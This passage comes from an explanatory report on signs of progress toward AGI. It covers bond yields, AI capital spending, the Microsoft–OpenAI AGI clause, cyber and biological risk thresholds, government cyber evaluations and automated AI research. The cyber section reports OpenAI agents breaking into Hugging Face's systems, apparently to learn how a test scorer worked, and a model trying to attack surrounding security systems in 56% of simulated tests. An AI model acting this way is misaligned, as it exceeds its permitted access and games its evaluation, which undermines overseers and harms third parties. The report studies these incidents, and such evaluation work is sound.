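| Earlier AGI forecasts, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later AGI forecasts, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The shifted-yield test needs many months of later data, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025. The falls are concentrated around releases that forecasters took as a sign of faster progress, a pattern that unrelated news would not easily explain. The result keeps its direction when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any one, two or three releases, but leaving out some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

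The 30-day estimates still call for caution. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, and with 30 trading days on either side of each, an average trading day that year belongs to about four windows, so the regression has to divide each day's change among them. The implied total is also hard to believe. If every release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, together they would have lowered them by three points, but ten-year yields ended 2025 higher than when ChatGPT came out. Overlap explains part of this, and some of the falls may have reversed after six weeks. The 15-day results deserve more weight because their windows overlap less.

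Taken literally, the standard formula would make the releases bad news. With θ equal to 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme event (extinction, or an economy so rich that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the growth figure adds up to 1.47 points, most of the growth that Americans normally expect. The probability figure adds up to 2.93 points, so the annual probability must have been at least 2.93% to begin with. At that rate, the chance of an extreme event within thirty years would be 59%, which is hard to reconcile with the low real yields of 2022.

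Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether the extreme event could be the whole explanation by comparing ordinary and inflation-protected bonds. Both would become worthless after an extinction, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect their relative price. The relative price did change for long maturities, in the direction one would expect if investors were predicting lower inflation, though the result was only marginally significant.

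Several other explanations are consistent with AI raising growth. In Maresca's later model, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds worry about their wages. The bond buyers save more and accept a lower yield, even though the economy is growing faster. The economist Ricardo Caballero proposes that AI's gains go to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they receive and so increase demand for safe assets. Shares did not rise on average around the same releases, which weakens both accounts. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded in those years, so much of the gain may not have shown up in share prices.

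Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise tax revenue, making US government debt safer and letting the government borrow more cheaply. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it. The insurance doesn't cover inflation, so its price wouldn't reflect a lower risk of the government using inflation to shrink its debts. But that lower risk wouldn't explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds fell as well.

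Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fall around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, and rise around releases of open-weight ones. One possible reason is that closed models direct profits to a few owners, while open ones spread the benefits among many users. That would make the distribution of gains look more important, and would fit the explanations from Maresca and Caballero better than the one about government debt. However, Andrews and Farboodi got similar results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open-weight models, to their sample, so the contrast needs more data.

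Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the bond evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" to the question in the paper's title, based on an earlier version that covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The 2026 version concludes that investors do take the possibility seriously, though the result has the same sign in both versions. The "No" makes sense if believing in transformative AI means expecting rapid growth, and the later conclusion makes sense if it means thinking that AI could change the economy enough to matter for government bonds. PIMCO, a large bond investor that profits when bond prices rise, expects that AI could hold interest rates down for years through demand for safe assets while still raising growth in the long run.

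The split by AGI forecasts also has a limitation. Yields fell around the "faster" releases but didn't rise around the "slower" ones, which Andrews and Farboodi suggest is because the slower ones weren't really bad news. The forecast probability of human-level AI by 2040 still rose by half a percentage point on average around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others. A model can disappoint people waiting for AGI under one definition and still be more capable than investors expected.

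### Capital spending as a forecast

Sarma and colleagues treat the capital spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as an implicit forecast by those companies. They put it at more than $300 billion a year, and compare it with the roughly $500 million that Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s expert systems boom, received over a decade. Their figure is already out of date. After the companies' first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware (2026) put their planned spending for 2026 at $725 billion in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

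To earn 10% a year on $725 billion of equipment that lasts five years, its owners need about $190 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff. The $725 billion is only one year's purchases. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $135 billion, if the latest reports are right, and some of that goes on costs. So the spending implies that someone expects AI revenue to grow a great deal, but not necessarily that they expect AGI. Some of the equipment also serves advertising and ordinary cloud computing, and the rest could pay for itself with systems that are only very good at programming and office work.

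Competitive pressure makes the forecast harder to interpret. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a rival will build something that destroys $1 trillion of the company's value. It could rationally spend up to $100 billion to prevent this. An outsider who sees that spending can't tell whether the company fears a likely small loss or an unlikely huge one. Sarma and colleagues add that the biggest technology companies have a lot of cash and few equally attractive places to invest it, so the scale of spending may partly reflect the industry's structure.

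The boldest predictions about AI often come from the companies that invest the most in it. A bold prediction helps justify the investment, and the investment then makes the prediction look credible, so it would be a mistake to count the two as independent evidence.

AI suppliers can also earn revenue from companies they invest in. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and OpenAI buys computing power from Microsoft. The Business Times' *OpenAI accounted for likely 70% of Microsoft’s AI sales, disclosures show* reports that OpenAI provided $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026. The 70% is an estimate, since Microsoft doesn't publish its AI sales for the full year. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* puts OpenAI's contribution in the following quarter at another $10 billion, almost 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.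 OpenAI also has paying customers, so not all of this money comes from investors. But Microsoft's AI sales and OpenAI's spending on computing are largely the same dollars, so an analyst who treats them as separate signs of demand will count those dollars twice.

Sales growth can account for the recent rise in OpenAI's valuation without any change in the odds of AGI, although the valuation looks like a more direct bet on AGI. The October 2025 restructuring valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at $135 billion, which makes the whole company worth about $500 billion. By September 2026, OpenAI hoped to raise money at about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*. Over roughly the same period, its reported annualised revenue rose from just over $20 billion to nearly $70 billion. The valuation went from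 about 25 times revenue to about 20 times, so investors are still paying for a lot of future growth.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the terms changed after that.

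OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that this gave it possible leverage over Microsoft, which worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter would have been too vague to settle a dispute.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a much more concrete test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profits can be measured, although judging what a system is *able* to earn still requires a forecast. The test has little to do with general intelligence, since a chatbot that was excellent at selling advertising might pass it, and a fully general system that OpenAI kept in its laboratory for safety reasons might not. It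 was quite a sensible protection for investors, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay what it had promised.

The companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel's decision would have affected some rights and left others alone:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
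|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | Not in the announcement |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | Ended |

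A panel would have stopped OpenAI from announcing AGI when it suited the company, but experts would still have disagreed about what AGI is. Those who favour a skill-learning definition and those who favour an economic one could look at the same system and vote differently, so the choice of panel members might have decided the outcome.

Under the October 2025 terms, a ruling that AGI had arrived would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though Ámbito notes that neither company has publicly confirmed the figure. At an annualised revenue of $70 billion, that would be $14 billion a year.

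In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. They amended the agreement again two months later. Under the terms both companies published on 27 April, the revenue share continues until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Neither company's April announcement mentions AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The full contract isn't public, but the inference seems sound for the revenue share, since a payment that doesn't depend on technological progress can't depend on AGI.

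Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, which lets OpenAI make deals with rivals such as Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue from the products it resells. The new terms also give both companies a date and a cap to plan their finances around. Less than five months later, OpenAI's president suggested at the Astra launch that the AGI era had begun. Under the old terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether OpenAI was about to declare AGI formally.

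## Cyber and biological capability thresholds

Microsoft and OpenAI could tie their revenue share to a date instead of AGI, but a government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons can't rely on a date because it doesn't know when an AI system will become dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments shouldn't wait for AGI either. It points out that an AI system can be a national security concern even if it can't fold clothes or drive a car and so doesn't qualify as AGI. The paper would base policy on three capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

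Hendrycks isn't against defining AGI, since he also led the work on the 100-point definition. But a model could score low on that scale and still be able to break into a hospital's network.

Attackers can also tolerate much less reliability than employers can. Every failure harms a firm that delegates a task to AI, whereas an attacker who fails 99 times may still do enormous damage on the hundredth try. An AI system can therefore become a security threat at a success rate far below the one at which a firm would start using it.

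### Working back from the harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do about them. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the company can measure it and identify a plausible way it could lead to severe harm. The harm must also be something people couldn't already cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

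OpenAI needs a threat model, an account of who would do the harm and what stops them now. For its lower biological threshold, the attacker is someone with basic technical training who wants to use a known biological or chemical agent but doesn't know how. A model would change the outcome if its help were good enough for such a novice to succeed. The most direct test compares novices who have the model with novices who don't. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must secure it against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

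If the threat model is wrong, the tests and thresholds based on it will be unreliable. For example, if would-be attackers mainly lack materials or practical skill, a model could pass every test of biological knowledge without making an attack more likely.

The 2021 baseline matters because small improvements compound. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by 20% compared with the previous one, a company that only compared its latest model with the last might never see a worrying jump. But after five models, the chance would be about 2.5 times as high as at the start.

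The definition also doesn't specify whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes. If 500 novices attempted an attack, the expected number of successes would be 0.05 in the first case and 500 in the second.

### OpenAI's cyber levels and Anthropic's biological ones

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes what CB-1 requires, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* covers CB-2. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of one.

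| Level | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
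| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of novel chemical or biological weapons |

Both companies use the lower level for an increase in familiar kinds of attack and the upper level for new kinds. OpenAI's biological levels draw the line in nearly the same place as Anthropic's, except that a model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level by producing a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

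The cyber levels depend less on human users than CB-1 and CB-2 do. OpenAI can test much of its cyber definition by giving a model a target and watching what it does. For CB-1, Anthropic has to find out how much the same person would achieve with and without the model, which is far harder.

The emphasis on automation also has a drawback, because AI might make human hackers vastly more productive before it automates their work, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* seems to address this by restating High to include models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. But the restated High also includes models that develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which brings it close to Critical. The two levels now differ mostly in how many systems the model can break into and how little help it needs.

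Anthropic has also reworded its upper level, CB-2. According to ConductAtlas, CB-2 previously covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. The change appears to raise the bar, because a model might save such a team a year of work and still be unable to replace a world-leading specialist.

The change in wording could affect real decisions. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it hadn't crossed CB-2. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording. The practical effect was limited, however, because Anthropic applied protective measures for both levels anyway, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*.

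OpenAI's upper level, Critical, is supposed to have much larger consequences than High. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. The 2025 framework committed the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising the framework in August 2026, so these definitions may change.

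### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The AI starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. The table combines that evaluation with AISI's later results and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

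| Model | Attempts that finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (June 2026) | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July 2026) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most cyber-capable US models, as of July 2026 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

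A newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, doubled the earlier version's completion rate. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that tested the model only at launch would have missed both changes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time-horizon method to a larger set of short cyber tasks. It uses an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by about 5.9 in a year.

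Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI can't tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without a token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The earlier trend seems fairly solid, since leaving out any one model only moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is unknown whether the two newer models began a faster trend.

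AISI's networks had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of an alert that ended the attack, a model that would otherwise finish 60% of the time would finish about 12% of the time. That rate might still satisfy an attacker with a hundred potential victims, who could expect about twelve successes.

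### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. The move from High to Critical took about seven months, but the High designation was a precaution, so the interval is only a rough guide to how quickly the underlying capability grew.

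Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of developing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, and it found and used two flaws that weren't publicly known. In assessments led by experts, it also turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system into working attacks.

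The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but this evidence covers only a few. Browsers and operating systems are a demanding sample, because their makers invest heavily in security and much other software depends on them. Still, outsiders can't check from the published results whether "many" is justified. The finding delayed a commercially important release, which makes it more credible than a finding of "not reached" would have been from the same company. However, it also advertises the product's capabilities, so the company had some incentive to report it.

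OpenAI responded by at first limiting Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and training the model to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts for abuse, but the calculation shows why refusals can't be the only safeguard.

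### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the case as an example of models breaking rules to pursue goals they had been given.

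The Hugging Face intrusion shows that AI models can use capabilities measured in tests to break into a real company's systems. This answers one objection to AISI's results, that models succeed only on networks built for them to attack. One break-in doesn't establish how often AI agents would succeed against other companies, and this one fell far short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

It also involved no malicious user. OpenAI's framework already accounted for this possibility by requiring safeguards against misbehaving models before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. That is only partly reassuring, because a company tests its most capable models before releasing them in public products.

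OpenAI later ran a simulation to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the intrusion and Astra's possible Critical status as separate developments, and Astra took no part in the intrusion. A model below the highest threshold had therefore already caused the kind of trouble the thresholds are meant to prevent.

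### What the biology trials found

Biological thresholds are harder to test because the outcome depends on what people can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the most direct test so far. In the study, 153 novices were randomly assigned to attempt laboratory work relevant to producing a virus, either with AI models or with only the internet. The whole series of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group.

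These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from cutting the success rate by almost four-fifths to nearly tripling it. Reliably detecting even a doubling would take about 320 people in each group. The trial is good evidence that the AI models of the time did not let most novices succeed, but it can't rule out an effect large enough to worry a security agency.

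The study's other limitation is that participants used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much stronger at many tasks. In cybersecurity, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. Models may not have improved as quickly in biology, but a result from mid-2025 is weak evidence of what a model released in late 2026 can do.

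Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes a much larger effect. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those who had only the internet. AISI checked feasibility in a laboratory.

Both results could be right, because writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out. A novice with a good protocol still has to handle cells and equipment, and may not notice when something has gone wrong. If lack of practical skill is the main obstacle, AISI's fivefold improvement could have little effect on the number of successful attacks. But AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, so relying on that obstacle would be unwise.

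Anthropic now treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as capable of CB-1. This is a stronger claim than anything in the trial, but treating a model as capable doesn't mean that a measurement has shown it to be. In 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 while it was still unsure whether the model needed them. A developer can sensibly take such precautions on a suspicion that a trial hasn't confirmed.

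For CB-2, gentic.news argues that a lack of good tests biases the verdict the other way, towards "not crossed", because a company has to find evidence before it can declare that a model has crossed the threshold. MCNAIR's reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one that Anthropic introduced in May 2026. They want Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run more tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. Those requests seem reasonable, particularly because nobody can run a full test of CB-2 without developing a new weapon.

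### Why a capability may not change the risk

Sarma and colleagues recommend judging a new capability by whether it meaningfully alters an existing risk, such as the balance between attackers and defenders. An AI that finds software flaws can help either side. In a test, Astra found two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and OpenAI began reporting them to the engine's maintainers. If they fix the flaws before anyone else finds them, Chrome's users will be safer than they were before the test.

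Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends heavily on how quickly a system's owner can install a fix. Chrome updates often, but Hendrycks and colleagues observe that power grids and water systems can go years or even decades without a fix, because the operators can't interrupt the service or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. AI could find flaws in these systems much faster than anyone can remove them. The same model might therefore make browsers safer and water systems less safe, and a single figure for the balance between attack and defence would not show this difference.

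Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A bank searching its own software for flaws needs much the same abilities as a criminal attacking the bank, so the restrictions reduce the benefit as well as the danger. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access over time.

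Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but whose release led to no cyber catastrophe. This is decent evidence that such models don't make catastrophe nearly certain, but weak evidence about smaller increases in risk. If GPT-5.5 had raised the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 5%, there would still be a 95% chance of getting through the first year without one.

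Real attacks have obstacles that tests leave out. AISI's simulations begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, and a criminal also has to turn a break-in into money without being caught. Biology has more of these obstacles. Hendrycks and colleagues use Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, to show what a group with limited expertise can do. But the cult had scientists and plenty of money, and its attempts to use biological weapons still failed. AI might have helped it avoid some of its mistakes, but we can't tell from this history whether knowledge alone would have been enough.

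### How long defenders have

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Neither is possible once anyone can download the weights, and users can often remove the safeguards too. So the delay before an open-weight model matches a closed one gives defenders time to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

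If defenders start work on the day a closed model comes out, their margin is the open-weight delay minus the time they need. If the margin is negative, the open-weight model comes out before they finish.

| Open-weight delay | Three-month programme | Six-month programme | Twelve-month programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | +1 month | −2 months | −8 months |
| 7 months | +4 months | +1 month | −5 months |
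| 10 months (top of the 2025 range) | +7 months | +4 months | −2 months |

A six-month programme would have finished on time anywhere in the 2025 range. In the newer range, it might finish between a month early and two months late, and taking a month to agree on a budget would use up the margin even in the best case.

Defenders can recover some time by acting on an earlier warning. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a programme that has to start two months before a threshold could begin when the best model's horizon is about three-quarters of the threshold value, and one that has to start eight months before could begin at about 30%. This can't help with very long projects, which it makes no sense to delay until a particular model appears. For example, ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* mentions that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national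 cyber defence that may take five years.

The delay depends on which capability worries defenders. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its parameters by 27 July 2026, finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. It came out just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish. But its average of 17 steps was much closer to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months old, than to Mythos Preview's. It took full control of what the target runs, the most serious kind of exploit in ExploitBench, in none of 41 tasks, while the best models averaged 20. One success in ten may be enough for a patient attacker, so the roughly three-month delay could be the relevant one for weakly defended networks.

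Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The DeepSeek model is weaker, and extra attempts won't help if it always gets stuck at the same step, but they may help if its failures are partly random.

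AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautions against drawing conclusions about anything other than cybersecurity. Open-weight developers have a strong commercial reason to make their models good at programming, which tends to make them better at cyber tasks too. They have less reason to make them good at virology, and could leave some of the relevant material out of the training data. The delay before open-weight models catch up could therefore be longer in biology, though it might also be shorter. A software company can sometimes issue a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months even in an emergency. To calculate its margin, a health ministry would need its own estimates of both the delay and the time its programme requires.

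## Automation of AI research and its strategic weight

AI systems that do AI research could speed up AI progress, which would leave a health ministry or a bank less time to prepare for a dangerous capability. Suppose the capability is eight years away at today's pace. If AI makes research three times as fast after two years, the remaining six years of progress will take two, and the capability will arrive after four years. Every other milestone that depends on better models would also arrive sooner. Many forecasters therefore treat the automation of AI research as the most important threshold before AGI.

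A system could automate AI research without being an AGI, because the work consists largely of writing software, running experiments and interpreting the results. Tom Davidson, of the non-profit Forethought Research, thinks the number of top researchers driving today's biggest innovations may be only in the "double digits". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains that if an AI system matched them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies. A million extra researchers wouldn't produce a million times the progress, though, and most of the disagreement is about how much they would produce.

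### The feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into steps. Researchers at an AI company and their AI assistants think of ideas and test them in experiments on the company's chips. The ideas that work raise algorithmic efficiency, so the company needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. It combines the better algorithms with chips and data to train a more capable model, which then helps with the next round of research.

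The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{loop strength} = r \times e \times c$$

Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. *c* is the gain in capability from 1% more efficiency, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *e* is the percentage by which research effort rises when the company's best model gains one point.

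If the loop strength is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress keeps accelerating even if the company never hires another person or buys another chip. Below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one. At 0.5, for example, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%.

Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put *c* at about 0.065. With these values, the loop sustains itself if *e* is above 1/0.065, or about 15% per point. To estimate *e*, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI's effect on engineers' productivity was close to zero at the start of that period, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. That works out at about 9% per point, which is below the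 15% threshold. The table shows how the result varies with the reported gain. Its first two rows use the range from METR's survey of technical workers.

| Productivity gain over 16 index points | Loop strength | Eventual result of a 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 1.2% |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4% |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3% |
| 12 times | 1.0 | No limit |

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 today. He and Cunningham's team agree that the loop is too weak, but disagree about how much stronger it would have to be.

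Both estimates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and AI's usefulness has been rising. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The result also depends on *r*. To calculate it, they use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but a newer estimate is that it grows tenfold. If research effort had still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for ruling out a self-sustaining loop.

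### Where it can stall

Most experiments need a lot of computing power. In 2024 OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing on final training runs, and most of the rest on experiments. If AI agents wrote experiments ten times faster but the company had no more chips to run them on, it could choose its experiments better (researchers call this skill "taste") but couldn't run ten times as many.

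Redwood Research's essay on easily checked software finds that AI's taste is poor in many fields and is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. Most machine-learning research at AI companies needs either taste or expensive tests. But the essay also argues that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninspired work, so a very fast engineer with mediocre taste would still be valuable. There is some evidence that taste is improving. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on AI research decisions, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

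Progress may also come in spurts, because the steps AI hasn't sped up limit overall efficiency, just as the tasks that still need humans limit economic growth. If AI nearly eliminates a step that uses half of the computation in training, efficiency almost doubles and then stalls until someone speeds up the rest. Some algorithmic ideas work well only with larger training runs, so a company that can't buy more chips may gain little from them.

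Running more copies of a model has limits too. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents can solve more problems in a given time, but not much harder ones. He acknowledges that he has less experimental data on this than he would like.

Revenue from better models can remove some of these bottlenecks by paying for more chips. But that takes longer than changing software, and other people can stop it. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

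The loop could also run at full speed and still produce a system with uneven abilities. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that most skills require practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. Automated researchers couldn't invent the data, because they couldn't judge success at a task they didn't yet understand. This argument seems right for work such as negotiating a merger, where results take months and nobody records most of what happens. It is much less persuasive for mathematics and hacking, where a laboratory can produce as many practice problems as it likes and check the answers automatically.

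### Automated coders, parity and self-sufficiency

Forecasters have defined several milestones on the way to automated AI research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts one of them, the "automated coder", an AI that can take over an AI company's coding work, though people might still choose the experiments.

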